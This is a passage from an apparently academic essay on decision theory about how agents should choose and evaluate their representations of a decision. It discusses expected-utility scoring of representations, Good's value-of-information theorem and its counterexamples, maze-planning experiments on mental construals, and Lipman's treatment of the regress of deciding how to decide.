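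Other consequences don't depend on which act the agent chooses. The most obvious is effort, since the analyst's two extra days cost $5,000 even if the company settles anyway. A representation can also comfort or distress the agent. Schwarz notes that someone anxious about a choice may reasonably make a decision just to stop worrying, so their reason is the effect of deciding, not the act they choose. Someone facing a medical choice might similarly adopt a simple two-row table for relief, and would get it whichever row ranked higher.

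Other people may also react to a representation. If a government comes to see a neighbouring country as an enemy and the neighbour finds out, the neighbour may arm itself before the government has done anything else. In the lawsuit, the other side might lower its demands when it learns that the company is considering an application to dismiss, even if the company would never have applied.

New options are harder to classify. The company could have applied for dismissal all along, in the sense that it would have applied if the directors had decided to. By adding the branch, the analyst allowed the directors to deliberate about applying. This is an immediate effect of the larger tree, and it occurs even if the directors then decide not to apply. But the larger tree saves them money only through the act of applying.

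The value of a representation includes the saving on the lawsuit, minus the cost of the analyst's time. It includes comfort and other people's reactions only if "cost" is stretched to cover them. But someone who judges adopting a representation by its consequences, like any other act, has no reason to leave them out. If they count, a representation that leads to poor choices can be rated above one that leads to better choices because it is soothing or impresses an opponent.

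### Evaluating what nobody chose

If adopting a representation is only sometimes an act, restricting the evaluation to those cases would leave out a walker who habitually sees every stranger as a threat. This would be strange, since the habit clearly does the walker good or harm.

Global consequentialism offers a way to assess an agent's representation of a decision. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. *Global Consequentialism* (2000), by Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, extends this test to everything else one might evaluate, including motives, rules and character traits, so that the right motive is the one with the best consequences. In a paper from the same year, Shelly Kagan calls the kinds of thing one can evaluate "evaluative focal points". Global consequentialism does not require that the agent be able to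 choose what is being evaluated.

Suppose that in a thousand walks home, one stranger intends to attack. A wary walker sees a threat fifty times, crosses the road each time, and avoids the attack. A relaxed walker never crosses and is attacked. If each crossing is a loss of 1 and the attack is a loss of 500, the wary walker loses 50 in total and the relaxed walker loses 500. The wary way of seeing strangers is therefore better, even though neither walker chose how to see them and 49 of the 50 crossings were unnecessary.

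The walker can't follow this ranking by deciding to be wary. In *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009), José Luis Bermúdez separates the roles a decision theory might play, which include guiding action, by letting an agent reason their way to a solution, and assessing what an agent has done. Global consequentialism assesses the walker's way of seeing but gives the walker no guidance when the footsteps sound. It can guide, for example, a self-defence instructor deciding which habits to teach or the walker deciding whether to take the course, because there is again an act to evaluate.

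When we evaluate an act, we compare it with the other acts the agent could perform. If this approach ignores ability, it isn't clear which ways of seeing strangers to compare. The best conceivable one would alarm the walker only about the single attacker, for a total loss of 1 over a thousand walks, and the wary walker's way of seeing would look poor beside it. One could limit the comparison to ways of seeing that are humanly possible, or to those this walker could acquire with training. But the narrower the limit, the closer one gets to asking what the walker could bring about by some act.

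A deeper objection is that a representation can have good consequences without being rational to hold. Suppose someone offers the photographer $20,000 to believe that the probability that Julia Roberts will be in Paris is 1/2. The belief may now be very useful, and the photographer has a reason to want it, or to take a pill that would produce it. But the offer has no bearing on where Roberts will be, so it is no reason to think the belief correct. A global consequentialist can accept this and say that the best belief is the most useful one, but that doesn't settle which probability a rational photographer should have.

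The traditional scope of decision theory supports the objection. Spohn explains in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will* that the theory is about how we should act given our beliefs and desires, and that evaluating the beliefs and desires themselves is traditionally not its task. The probabilities and utilities in a representation stand for beliefs and desires, so ranking representations by their consequences partly involves evaluating those beliefs and desires.

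The objection seems right about probabilities, but in representing a decision the analyst also has to choose how many branches to draw and where to stop. Two analysts with the same beliefs and desires could reasonably draw trees of different sizes because one has an hour and the other has a week. Practical reasons seem to be the right kind of reasons for this choice. No fact about the lawsuit determines how much of it a busy person ought to write down, and it makes sense to decide by how useful the extra detail is likely to be. In *Framing it right?*, Mamou (2024) takes a similar approach for agents with limited capacities, proposing that they represent a situation in the way that achieves the ends they care about.

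## Scoring a representation by expected utility

If practical reasons can settle how much of a lawsuit to write down, an agent needs a way to weigh the benefits of extra detail against its drawbacks. The saving from the company's larger decision tree was calculated from that tree's own figures and concerned a single claim. A general method has to compare representations that disagree with each other and cover every occasion when the agent will use them.

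### Building the score

Start with a class of problems, such as every claim a company will face over ten years or every trip someone makes to work. For each problem, find the act that the representation recommends and work out that act's expected utility. Then average these figures over the class, giving more weight to problems that come up more often, and subtract the cost of using the representation. In symbols, the value of a representation R is

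V(R) = Σ w(d) × EU(a(R, d)) − C(R)

The sum runs over the problems d in the class. w(d) is the share of the class that problem d makes up, so the weights add up to 1. a(R, d) is the act to choose in problem d according to R, and EU(a(R, d)) is its expected utility in that problem. C(R) is the average disutility of using R once, on the same scale as the utilities.

The expected utilities come from the scoring standpoint, which is the set of probabilities and utilities used to calculate the value. Whose probabilities and utilities these should be is a further question. They can't simply come from R, because a representation could then score well by leaving out unfavorable possibilities. For example, a commuter whose table has no column for heavy traffic expects every bus ride to be worth 1. If traffic is heavy half the time, the rides are worth −0.5 on average, and the score should use that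 figure.

R affects the sum only through the acts it recommends, so two representations that recommend the same acts throughout the class can differ only in cost. Extra detail is worth something only if it changes what the agent does in at least one problem. (The formula leaves out comfort and other people's reactions.)

### The daily bus

In Bradley's bus example, taking the bus is worth −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic, and walking is worth −1. Suppose you make the trip every working day, and each day the probability of heavy traffic, p, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecast gives each day's p, but you look at it only if your representation of the trip includes traffic.

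If you leave traffic out of your representation, you have no reason to do different things on different days. Always walking is worth −1 on average. Taking the bus is worth 1 − 3p on a given day, and since p averages 1/2, always taking it is worth −1/2 on average. The best you can do is therefore to take the bus every day.

If you include traffic, you take the bus whenever p is below 2/3 and walk otherwise. You take the bus on two thirds of days, and on those days p averages 1/3, so the rides are worth 1 − (3 × 1/3) = 0 on average. On the remaining third, you walk, which is worth −1. The average over all days is (2/3 × 0) + (1/3 × −1) = −1/3.

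Including traffic therefore raises expected utility by 1/6 per trip. The whole gain comes from the third of days when the forecast leads you to walk. On those days p averages 5/6, so the bus would have been worth −1.5, and walking is better by half a unit. Including traffic is worthwhile if looking up the forecast and thinking about it lowers utility by less than 1/6 per trip.

There are intermediate possibilities too. You might note only whether heavy traffic is more likely than not, or you might find a live camera that shows the road itself:

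| What the representation includes | Best policy | Average value before costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about traffic | Always take the bus | −1/2 |
| Whether p is above or below 1/2 | Bus if below, walk if above | −3/8 |
| The exact value of p | Bus if below 2/3, walk if above | −1/3 |
| The actual traffic | Bus if light, walk if heavy | 0 |

The rough version in the second row gains 1/8, three quarters of what the exact forecast gains. The exact forecast is therefore preferable only if it costs less than 1/24 more per trip. The camera is worth far more than either forecast because it removes the uncertainty rather than describing it better.

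Adding a column for traffic would achieve nothing by itself. Without a forecast or a camera, you would have to give heavy traffic a probability of 1/2 every morning, and you would still take the bus, as before. The gain comes from information that the richer representation leads you to collect and use.

### Free information and Good's theorem

A well-known theorem seems to imply that such a gain can never be negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, in Savage's decision theory, choosing after looking at free evidence has an expected utility at least as high as choosing without it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) reports that Ramsey had reached the result in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson had anticipated Good's argument in a 1931 paper.

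The proof is short. Suppose you have to choose one of the acts A₁ to Aₙ, and you can first find out which of the propositions E₁ to Eₘ is true. If you choose now, you must pick one act for all the cases, so you pick the act with the highest average:

EU(choose now) = maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(Aⱼ given Eₖ)

If you find out first, you can pick the best act in each case, and the value of doing so is the average of these best values:

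EU(find out first) = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ given Eₖ)

The second figure can't be lower than the first, because whatever you find out, you can still choose the act you would have chosen without the evidence. It is higher if the evidence might lead you to a better act. In the daily bus example, the first figure is −1/2 and the second is −1/3.

A richer representation is guaranteed to be at least as good as a simpler one, apart from the time and effort of using it, if it lists the same acts, only subdivides the simpler one's states, and has probabilities and utilities that match those of the scoring standpoint, and if the agent uses it without mistakes. Richer representations often fail to meet these conditions.

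Mistakes can cancel the gain from including traffic, even if the forecast is free. Suppose you are anxious about being late and take heavy traffic to be twice as likely as the forecast says. You will then walk whenever p is above 1/3, which is two thirds of days. You take the bus on the other third, when p averages 1/6 and the ride is worth 1/2 on average. Your overall average is (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × −1) = −1/2, the same as if you had ignored traffic. If you exaggerated the risk any further, you would do better with the simpler table.

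Good's theorem also concerns agents who know all the possibilities and are unsure only which one is true. A richer representation may introduce possibilities that the agent had never considered. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that information can have negative value for an agent who is unaware of some possibilities, even if he has correct probabilities for the events he is aware of and understands his acts and payoffs. This can happen because he misreads what his own changing awareness reveals. Suppose a commuter thinks of roadworks only on days when there are signs by the road. On other days, not having thought of roadworks is evidence that there aren't any, but the commuter can't use this evidence without thinking of roadworks.

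The proof also assumes that learning something doesn't change what an act is worth in a given state. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who prefers the novel for its suspense. Reading a plot summary first would reveal the villain and spoil the book, so it is rational to choose without it. Schwarz points out that what you learn from the summary includes the fact that you now know the plot, and knowing the plot spoils the book whoever the villain is. Adopting a representation can have similar effects. For example, someone who prices every item of a holiday before choosing it may enjoy the holiday less.

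Another of Schwarz's examples involves a psychologist who has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks you would take if you had no evidence about them. The other box is empty. Someone who has seen what she did offers you a note that you think is 90% likely to name the right box. Assuming causal decision theory, you can expect to get the dollar if you ignore the note, but only $0.90 if you read it, because you will then do what it says. Although the note is good evidence, it might lead you to reject the box you would otherwise have taken, which is where the psychologist tried to put the dollar.

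The theorem also requires precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose. The completely ignorant photographer, whose beliefs the wide interval view represents by a set of probabilities, is such an agent. So although more detail often helps, an agent can't assume that it always will, even when it is free.

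### Quality against efficiency

In practice, adding detail to a representation usually takes effort, so Bradley weighs the quality of the decisions the representation leads to against the efficiency of reaching them. A table that omits the weather may lead you to the wrong choice about taking an umbrella, but every feature you add requires another judgement about its probability or utility.

V(R) puts quality and inefficiency on one scale, measuring quality by the average expected utility of the recommended acts and inefficiency by C(R). Bradley adds that the effort a decision justifies depends on what is at stake, as the daily bus example shows. If arriving early, walking and arriving very late all mattered ten times as much to you, while checking the forecast took the same effort, the gain from including traffic would rise from 1/6 to 5/3 per trip, so a forecast that was too much trouble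 before might now be well worth checking.

The trade-off also applies to which features to include. Bradley calls a feature relevant if the choice of act is sensitive to the values you might reasonably give it. Whether to take an umbrella depends on the probability of rain and how much you mind getting wet, but not on the probability of a dust storm on Mars or how much you mind being hungry, since an umbrella has no effect on hunger. Bradley counts one feature as more relevant than another if the expected values of the acts are more sensitive to it.

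These two definitions can give different answers. Suppose p varies only between 0 and 1/2. The expected value of taking the bus then ranges from 1 down to −1/2, so it is very sensitive to traffic. But every day, taking the bus is better than walking, so you gain nothing by including traffic. The first definition, which is based on the choice, gives the right answer here, but it isn't sufficient by itself either. If p always stayed very close to 2/3, the forecast would often change your choice, but you would gain very little because the two acts would be almost equally good. The benefit of including a feature depends on how often it changes the choice and on how much better the new choice is.

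How well a representation scores also depends on what the agent cares about and can judge. A meteorologist can easily include air pressure, while most people would have to look up what it means for the chance of rain.

C(R) doesn't always rise with the amount of detail in R. Oliva and Zahn (2018), in *The choice environment, constraints, and rational procedures*, consider someone buying a hard drive from an online shop that displays ten products per page. To compare them all, the buyer must click through page after page. But if the shop has sorted the list by price and the buyer cares only about price, the buyer can take the first product. Using the long list then takes almost no effort, because the shop has already compared the products. C(R) therefore depends on how the environment presents the options as well as how many things R includes.

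### Does the score come too late?

The calculation has a drawback for someone who faces a single choice. To find out whether a table that leaves out traffic is good enough for today's trip, you would have to compare the act it recommends with the best available act, which you can't identify without considering traffic. You would therefore have to solve the problem before you knew how to represent it, which makes the representation redundant.

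Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, describe the same difficulty for theories of how the mind simplifies a situation. Calculating exactly how useful a simplification is requires simulating the full situation, so an agent who compared several simplifications this way would do more work than one who included everything from the start.

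The objection is correct about exact scores for individual choices, but it has much less force against scores for policies, because an agent can calculate those in advance. To work out the figures −1/2 and −1/3, you need to know how the probability of heavy traffic varies over the year, but not what it will be on any particular day. You could do the calculation once and use the result for years. Suppose doing the calculation lowers your utility by 2 and using the forecast lowers it by 1/12 per trip. Including traffic then gains 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12 per trip, which makes up for the calculation after 24 trips. Someone else could also do the calculation for you, as when an employer tells its staff to check the forecast before they set out.

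This reply works best for problems that recur in much the same form. The gain of 1/6 is an average over ordinary mornings, so it is a poor guide to the morning of a job interview, when arriving very late would be much worse than −2. You could put the interview in a class with other important appointments, but that class has fewer members and you know less about it. For a problem unlike any you have met, the only suitable class may be so broad that its average is barely relevant.

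An agent can also settle for an estimate of a representation's expected utility. Chen and colleagues mention proposals that people learn from experience how useful various simplifications tend to be, or look for the best plan they can find within a time limit. They object that these strategies don't transfer easily to new tasks, or may waste effort on simplifications that the agent then discards. Their own proposal doesn't use expected utility to score representations, and it successfully predicts what people remember.

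### Obstacles in a maze

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which *Nature* published in 2022, asked whether people simplify problems in the way that a formula of this kind recommends. They call a simplified representation a construal, and define its value as

VOR(c) = U(π꜀) − C(c)

Here c is the set of causes and effects a planner considers, π꜀ is the best plan for the simplified problem, U(π꜀) is the utility of carrying out that plan in the actual problem, and C(c) is the number of causes and effects in c. This is V(R) for a single problem, with a very simple measure of cost. Suppose you plan how to move a coffee table and ignore the couch behind you. The plan may look perfect, but you back into the couch when you carry it out, and U(π꜀) includes that collision.

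In the experiments, people moved a blue dot through a maze on a computer screen. Each maze in the first set had a fixed cross of black walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles, which changed position from one maze to the next. The model subtracts 1 from the score for every step and 1 for every obstacle that the planner includes, so including an obstacle raises the score only if it saves more than about one step. With seven obstacles to include or leave out, there are 2⁷, or 128, possible construals. The researchers' program solved the maze under each construal and then tested every plan in the real maze.

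That is precisely the redundant procedure that the objection describes, and Ho and colleagues warn against reading it as an account of what goes on in people's heads. They wanted to know whether people end up paying attention to the obstacles that the best construals include, however they manage it. The five planning experiments had 825 participants:

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Evidence of attention |
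|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 161 | Solve 12 mazes with everything in view | Reported awareness of each obstacle |
| Planning first | 162 | Solve the same mazes, with obstacles that vanish after the first step | Reported awareness |
| Critical mazes | 156 | Solve four mazes in which some important obstacles are far from the best route | Memory for locations, or reported awareness |
| Uncovering, initial mazes | 167 | Reveal hidden obstacles with the mouse before moving | Which obstacles people uncovered, and for how long |
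| Uncovering, critical mazes | 179 | The same | The same |

The researchers registered the model's predictions before collecting the data, and the predictions matched all these kinds of evidence. People were more aware of the obstacles that the model included, remembered their locations more accurately and confidently, and were more likely to uncover them.

People might remember an obstacle because they had looked at it or steered around it, without having used it to plan. Ho and colleagues therefore ran two kinds of control experiment. In one, 336 people saw the same patterns for as long as earlier participants had, but were only waiting for a red dot to appear. In the other, 324 people followed a trail of breadcrumbs along the routes earlier participants had taken, so they made the same moves without having to plan them. The model still helped predict what the planners remembered after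 the researchers accounted for what both control groups remembered.

Another explanation is that people search through possible routes without simplifying the maze, starting with the most promising, and might notice obstacles only as a side effect. Ho and colleagues compared their model with ten other predictors. Two came from methods of searching for routes, two from theories about how people divide up a space or anticipate where they will go, and the rest from simple facts such as an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal or the path. When they combined all the predictors and removed one at a time, removing their own model worsened the fit the most or second most in every case. It came second, for example, in predicting awareness of obstacles in the original mazes, where an obstacle's distance from the path mattered more than whether the model included it.

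### Attention and imagined collisions

Later work has given proximity a larger role. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* reanalyses two of these datasets and adds an eye-tracking experiment. People who were aware of an obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, including those the original model treats as irrelevant. Their awareness also matched the model's predictions more closely when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right, which fits older findings that people can attend more easily to one side of what they see.

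A modified version of the model averaged each obstacle's predicted importance with that of its neighbours within three squares, as if a spotlight were shining on the whole group. It fitted all three datasets better than the original. In the new experiment, the improvement came from mazes in which the relevant obstacles were on both sides.

These results suggest that the number of obstacles in a representation is a poor measure of the effort it takes. When you are already looking at one part of the maze, including another obstacle there may take almost no effort, while ignoring it may take some. A person who includes a few irrelevant neighbours may therefore be doing better than the original formula implies. People in the same study also solved mazes faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the original model, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that this may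 partly be because mazes with the relevant obstacles on one side were easier, and since people solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds, there was little room for improvement. Still, speed is some evidence of how much effort a representation takes, and this result doesn't support the original formula's ranking of construals.

Switching from one representation to another also takes effort. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* reports two experiments, with 377 and 294 adults, in which participants could choose between families of simplified representations. A model in which people avoid both complexity and switching explained their good choices, their bad choices and their reaction times. This could explain why people often stick with an unhelpful way of seeing a problem. If the effort of switching outweighs what the better representation would gain on this occasion,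 keeping the current one has the higher value, even though someone starting afresh should choose the better one.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the approach beyond mazes to driving. A driver who thinks only about the car being overtaken may plan a manoeuvre that would hit another car in the passing lane, so a construal that includes both cars has a higher behavioural utility. The paper also adds attentional biases to the model so that it can describe drivers who overlook things they should consider.

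The most direct challenge comes from Chen and colleagues, who doubt that people compare simplifications at all. On their "just-in-time" model, a person builds the representation while planning. The person starts with only a few things, such as the dot, the goal and the central walls, and imagines heading for the goal. Before each step, the person checks whether anything is in the way. If so, the person adds that obstacle to the representation and plans a new route. Obstacles that haven't mattered for a while tend to drop out of memory, and so out of the representation.

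Suppose there are two equally short routes to the goal, and an obstacle blocks one of them. The value-guided model always includes the obstacle, because a planner who doesn't know about it might take the blocked route. The just-in-time model includes it only if the person happens to try the blocked route first.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed all the data from Ho's planning experiments. Their model and the value-guided one predicted memory in the critical mazes almost equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. But theirs was much better at predicting which obstacles people would uncover with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 in the initial mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 in the critical ones.

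In a different task, people predicted where a ball would land after bouncing off a series of obstacles. In a first experiment, with 220 participants, both models again predicted memory well, but their predictions were too similar to separate the models clearly. A second experiment, with 50 participants, used scenes for which the models' predictions differed. Some obstacles were certain to be hit but made no difference to where the ball ended up. Others had only about an even chance of being hit but would change the result if they were. The value-guided model predicts that people will remember the second kind better, because only those obstacles affect the answer, but people remembered the first kind better. Their memory correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model's predictions and at −0.65 with the value-guided model's.

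This is strong evidence against the value-guided model as a description of how people make such predictions. But it doesn't show that people wasted effort on the obstacles that made no difference, because finding out that an obstacle makes no difference would require imagining the ball's path both with and without it, which is more work than including it. The redundancy objection applies to the mind as much as to a decision theorist, and building a representation along the way may be a sensible response.

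Chen and colleagues test this idea with a score that includes the cost of finding a representation as well as the cost of having one:

V(A) = E[U(A)] − α × (cost of computation) − β × (cost of representation)

A is a planning method, E[U(A)] is the expected utility of the plans it produces, and α and β set how much each kind of penalty matters. In 40 randomly generated mazes, the just-in-time method scored highest for most values of α and β. The value-guided method scored highest only when there was no penalty for computation and a small penalty for representing obstacles. Including every obstacle scored highest when the penalty for computation was large and the penalty for representing obstacles was small.

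So the consequences of a representation can matter even when nobody compares representations. The person in the maze doesn't choose which obstacles to include, just as the walker doesn't choose to see a stranger as a threat, but we can evaluate the method that produced the representation. For familiar problems, the two approaches might work together. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone crossing their home town may start from landmarks that have proved useful before and fill in the rest on the way. The landmarks would be a policy whose value past trips have established, and filling in the rest would deal with whatever is new.

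### From how people plan to how they should

The experiments provide good evidence that people leave things out when they plan, and that what they include depends on their goal. It is harder to establish whether they simplify rationally. Ho and colleagues present their formula as a normative standard, and its success in predicting behaviour could mean that people come close to meeting it. But the formula is a standard of rationality only if its penalty for keeping an obstacle in mind matches the real burden on people, which no one has measured. The penalty of one step per obstacle is a convenient assumption.

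When people depart from the predictions, researchers can add a cost for switching or for attention that makes the behaviour look efficient. These costs may well be real, but if the only evidence for a cost is that it makes people's choices come out as optimal, it can't also support the claim that their choices are optimal. Independent evidence of the cost, such as how long people take or how many mistakes they make when they have to remember more, would help to avoid this circular reasoning.

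Even if people matched the formula perfectly, that wouldn't show that an agent ought to judge representations by their expected utility. People might be wrong to follow it, for instance because accuracy matters in its own right, or because the way someone divides up the possibilities already expresses some of what they value.

The mazes are also simpler than problems in which it is hard to choose a representation. In Ho's model, every construal has the same possible positions, moves and utilities as the full maze and differs only in which obstacles it leaves out. The researchers can therefore test any plan in the full maze and count the steps. To score the photographer's two tables in the same way, someone would first need a probability that Julia Roberts is in Paris, and the tables differ on that probability.

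## Whose probabilities and utilities do the scoring

Scoring the photographer's two tables requires a probability that Julia Roberts is in Paris. That probability is 1/3 in the three-city table, which favours staying, and 1/2 in the two-region table, which favours flying. An evaluator can therefore use either table's probability to score the other table.

### Each table recommends itself

Treating dollars as utilities and ignoring the effort of using either table, the scores are:

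| Scoring standpoint | Adopt the three-city table (and stay) | Adopt the two-region table (and fly) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris has probability 1/3 | $6,667 | $5,667 |
| Paris has probability 1/2 | $5,000 | $5,500 |

Each table scores better than the other when its own probabilities are used. If Paris has probability 1/3, as in the three-city table, adopting the two-region table loses $1,000. If Paris has probability 1/2, as in the two-region table, adopting the three-city table loses $500.

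The same thing would happen with any two rival representations that list the same acts. A representation leads the agent to the act with the highest expected utility according to its own figures, so by those figures no other representation can lead to a better act. The photographer therefore can't defend the three-city table by pointing out that it earns $1,000 more. The fact that $1,000 is more than $500 doesn't help either, because the two losses are calculated from different probabilities. Anyone who compares them is in effect giving the two tables equal weight, and needs a reason to do so.

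By its own probabilities and utilities, a representation can score lower than one that takes less work to use. Suppose drawing up the three-city table takes so long that the photographer misses another job worth $1,200. Even with Paris at 1/3, the three-city table is then worth only $5,467, and the photographer should use the two-region table. A representation can also score lower than one that draws on better information. If the photographer could copy a colleague who knows where Roberts is, the expected earnings by the three-city table's figures would be (1/3 × $5,000) + (2/3 × $10,000) = $8,333. But neither of the photographer's tables contains evidence that the other lacks.

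### Adding a third standpoint

The photographer might instead be unsure which table has the right probability, and give the three-city table's figure a weight of q and the two-region table's figure a weight of 1 − q. Adopting the three-city table then gains $1,000 with weight q and loses $500 with weight 1 − q. It is the better choice if

1,000q > 500(1 − q)

which is true when q is greater than 1/3.

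A shorter way to get this answer is to average the probabilities first. Someone who gives the two figures these weights should put the probability of Paris at q/3 + (1 − q)/2, or 1/2 − q/6. Staying is better than flying when that probability is below 4/9, which happens exactly when q is greater than 1/3. The two methods agree because expected utility is an average, so it makes no difference whether the photographer averages the scores or averages the probabilities and then calculates one score.

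The third standpoint therefore settles the matter only by replacing both tables. Once the photographer has a single probability for Paris, neither table is needed, and going back to one of them can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the photographer could also split the job with a colleague, which would earn $3,400 if Roberts is in Paris and $7,400 if she is in America. Splitting the job is not the best act under either table. It is worth $6,067 with Paris at 1/3, less than staying, and $5,400 with Paris at 1/2, less than flying. But if q is 0.3, the averaged probability of Paris is 0.45, and splitting the job is worth $5,600, compared with $5,550 for flying and $5,500 for staying, so a photographer who adopts either table will miss the best act.

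The photographer also needs a way to choose q. Knowing nothing about which table is right, the photographer might give each a weight of 1/2. The probability of Paris is then 5/12, and staying is better. But another table divided Paris into two districts and gave the city a probability of 1/2. If the photographer includes that table and weights all three equally, the three-city table gets a weight of exactly 1/3, and staying and flying tie. Equal weights for tables therefore have the same problem as equal probabilities within a table, because the result depends on what the photographer counts.

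This case is fairly easy because both tables measure success in dollars. Suppose the photographer owes $5,000 in rent, and a third table assigns a utility of 1 to earning at least that much and 0 to earning less. Flying always pays the rent, so it scores 1, while staying scores 2/3 if Paris has probability 1/3. To weigh the 1/3 of a unit that staying loses against the $1,000 that flying loses in the three-city table, the photographer must decide how many dollars a unit is worth, which neither table specifies. Harris's *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* (2021) argues that people who are uncertain about what is valuable can only sometimes make such comparisons.

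### Deciding how to decide

Choosing a table is a decision, so to evaluate it the photographer needs a representation whose acts are the available tables. But that choice may also have several reasonable representations, with different values of q. Choosing among them is another decision, which needs another representation, and so on.

The list of acts raises the same problem as the probabilities. Colorni and Tsoukiàs (2023), in *What is a decision problem?*, define an analyst's decision problem as dividing a set of alternatives into classes, such as the ones to choose and the rest. They argue that constructing this set is itself a decision problem. In one of their examples, a client wants to serve a city of 20 districts with as few facilities as possible, where each facility covers its own district and the ones next to it. Each district either gets a facility or doesn't, so there are 2²⁰,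 or 1,048,576, alternatives. An algorithm can search these for the best one, but the search doesn't include mobile facilities or ones that straddle a boundary, because someone chose to leave them out of the set.

Holly Smith (1991) asks in the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide* whether there is a regress problem, and the answer depends on what the regress is supposed to be. An agent can't be required to choose a representation before making any choice, since nobody, including the analyst with the decision trees, can deliberately choose every representation they use. Justification is a more serious worry. Lin observes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that in daily life we stop at some finite point, and takes the problem to be explaining what would make it rational to stop there.

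*Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, by Schwarz, argues that expected utility theory gives a strange answer about when to stop thinking if further thought is treated as an option that takes effort. Suppose the photographer gives Paris a probability of 1/3 and can stay, fly, or calculate which is better and then do it. The calculation takes $100 worth of effort, and the photographer thinks it is 80% likely to favour staying. Calculating is then worth (0.8 × $6,667) + (0.2 × $5,667) − $100 = $6,367, which is less than the $6,667 from staying without calculating. As long as the result of the calculation is not evidence about where Roberts is, the value of calculating is an average of the values of staying and flying, minus the value of the effort, so at least one of them is always better than calculating.

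Schwarz attributes the result to the kind of agent the theory describes. An ideal agent who knows their own probabilities and utilities already knows everything that follows from them, including which act has the highest expected utility, and would be foolish to give up anything to find out. When we ask whether calculating is worthwhile, we have in mind an agent who doesn't see everything that follows from what they know. The standard theory doesn't describe such an agent, so it can't be used to work out when that agent should stop calculating.

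### Lipman's construction

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), the economist Barton Lipman tries to model such an agent without assuming the regress away. He starts with a choice between $100 and f(1) dollars, where f is a very complicated function written down in front of you. For example, f(1) might be 0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 if it is not. You have all the information you need to work out which option pays more, but you don't know the answer.

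Lipman treats this ignorance as uncertainty about the state of the world. You regard it as possible that the number is prime and possible that it isn't, although one of these is logically impossible. Suppose you think it is 60% likely not to be prime. Taking f(1) dollars is then worth $120 to you, so without further thought you would take them. If you could find out first, you would take $200 if the number is not prime and $100 if it is, which is worth (0.6 × $200) + (0.4 × $100) = $160 before costs. Calculation can be worthwhile here, unlike in Schwarz's example, because you learn something about the payoffs from it.

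You may also be unsure how much effort the calculation will take. If it is equally likely to cost $10 or $90, the average cost is $50, so calculating is worth only $110 and the $120 gamble is better. But perhaps you could find out for $5 how hard the calculation is. You would then calculate if it is easy, for a value of $150, and gamble if it is hard, for a value of $120. That averages $135, or $130 after paying the $5, so investigating first is better than calculating or gambling straight away. You may also be unsure how reliable the investigation is, which starts a regress.

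Lipman builds it up as follows:

1. Begin with a set of actions, D₀, a set of states, S₀, that describes your uncertainty about them, and a utility function that says how good each action seems to you in each state.
2. Add computations. A computation gives an output that depends on the state, such as "prime" or "not prime".
3. Form the set D₁ of decision procedures. A procedure either takes an action at once or runs a computation and, depending on the output, takes an action or runs another computation.
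4. Add new states to describe your uncertainty about these procedures, such as how much they cost, and extend the utility function to cover them. How good the original actions seem must not change.
5. Use the enlarged set of states to form a larger set of procedures, D₂, and continue.

The regress would stop at a set of options O for which

O = D(U(O))

where U(O) is all your uncertainty about the options in O, and D(U(O)) is the set of options you have for resolving that uncertainty. Such a set is called a fixed point, because applying the construction to it adds nothing. Every way of thinking further about your options would already be one of them.

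The levels D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on don't generally lead to a fixed point, even if you collect the procedures from all of them. A procedure could run a computation about the original states, then one that became available only at the next level, then one from the level after that, without end. No numbered level contains this whole procedure, although each of its steps belongs to one. Lipman therefore continues the construction past all the finite levels, using infinite numbers called transfinite ordinals, and proves that it eventually reaches a fixed point.

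The proof depends on limits to how varied a single procedure can be. The number of possible outputs limits how many different histories (sequences of computations and their outputs) a procedure can produce. Lipman also assumes a limit on how many components of your uncertainty one computation can draw on. Some levels are so high that no sequence of lower levels within these bounds leads all the way up to them. Any procedure you could construct at such a level must already have appeared at a lower one.

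Some limit on computations is necessary. If there were a computation for every way of dividing the states into two groups, there would be more procedures than states, because a set has more subsets than members. The states could not describe all your uncertainty about the procedures, so there would be no fixed point. But the limit can be infinitely large, so the assumption is weak. Under stronger assumptions (finitely many outputs, procedures that must stop within a fixed number of steps, and computations that draw on finitely many components), the procedures from all the finite levels together already form a fixed point.

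### What the theorem establishes

Before Lipman's paper, it seemed inconsistent to say that people choose actions imperfectly because thinking takes effort, but choose perfectly how to think. Lipman answers that once a model includes every option people perceive and every way they could refine their perceptions, it is harmless to assume that they choose whichever option seems best to them, even though that option may be a serious mistake.

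The theorem establishes that a suitable set of options, states and utilities exists, but it doesn't show how to construct one, and it takes your perceptions as given. In the photographer's case, the model's options would include "use the three-city table" and "use the two-region table", and its utility function would have to reflect how good each seems to the photographer. A fixed point exists whichever table seems better, but it is a different one in each case. Lipman answers the charge of inconsistency without saying whose probabilities to use for scoring.

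Lipman acknowledges this gap and points out that it is hard to get from the facts of a problem to someone's perception of it, partly because perception depends on how the problem is presented. A player might have a list of 45,000 strategies, the first of which is worse than another whatever happens. If the better one is in the second row, the player will probably notice and avoid the first. If it is in the 20,000th row, the player may well not notice. Reordering the rows could therefore change what a player of limited rationality does, although it makes no difference to an ideal one.

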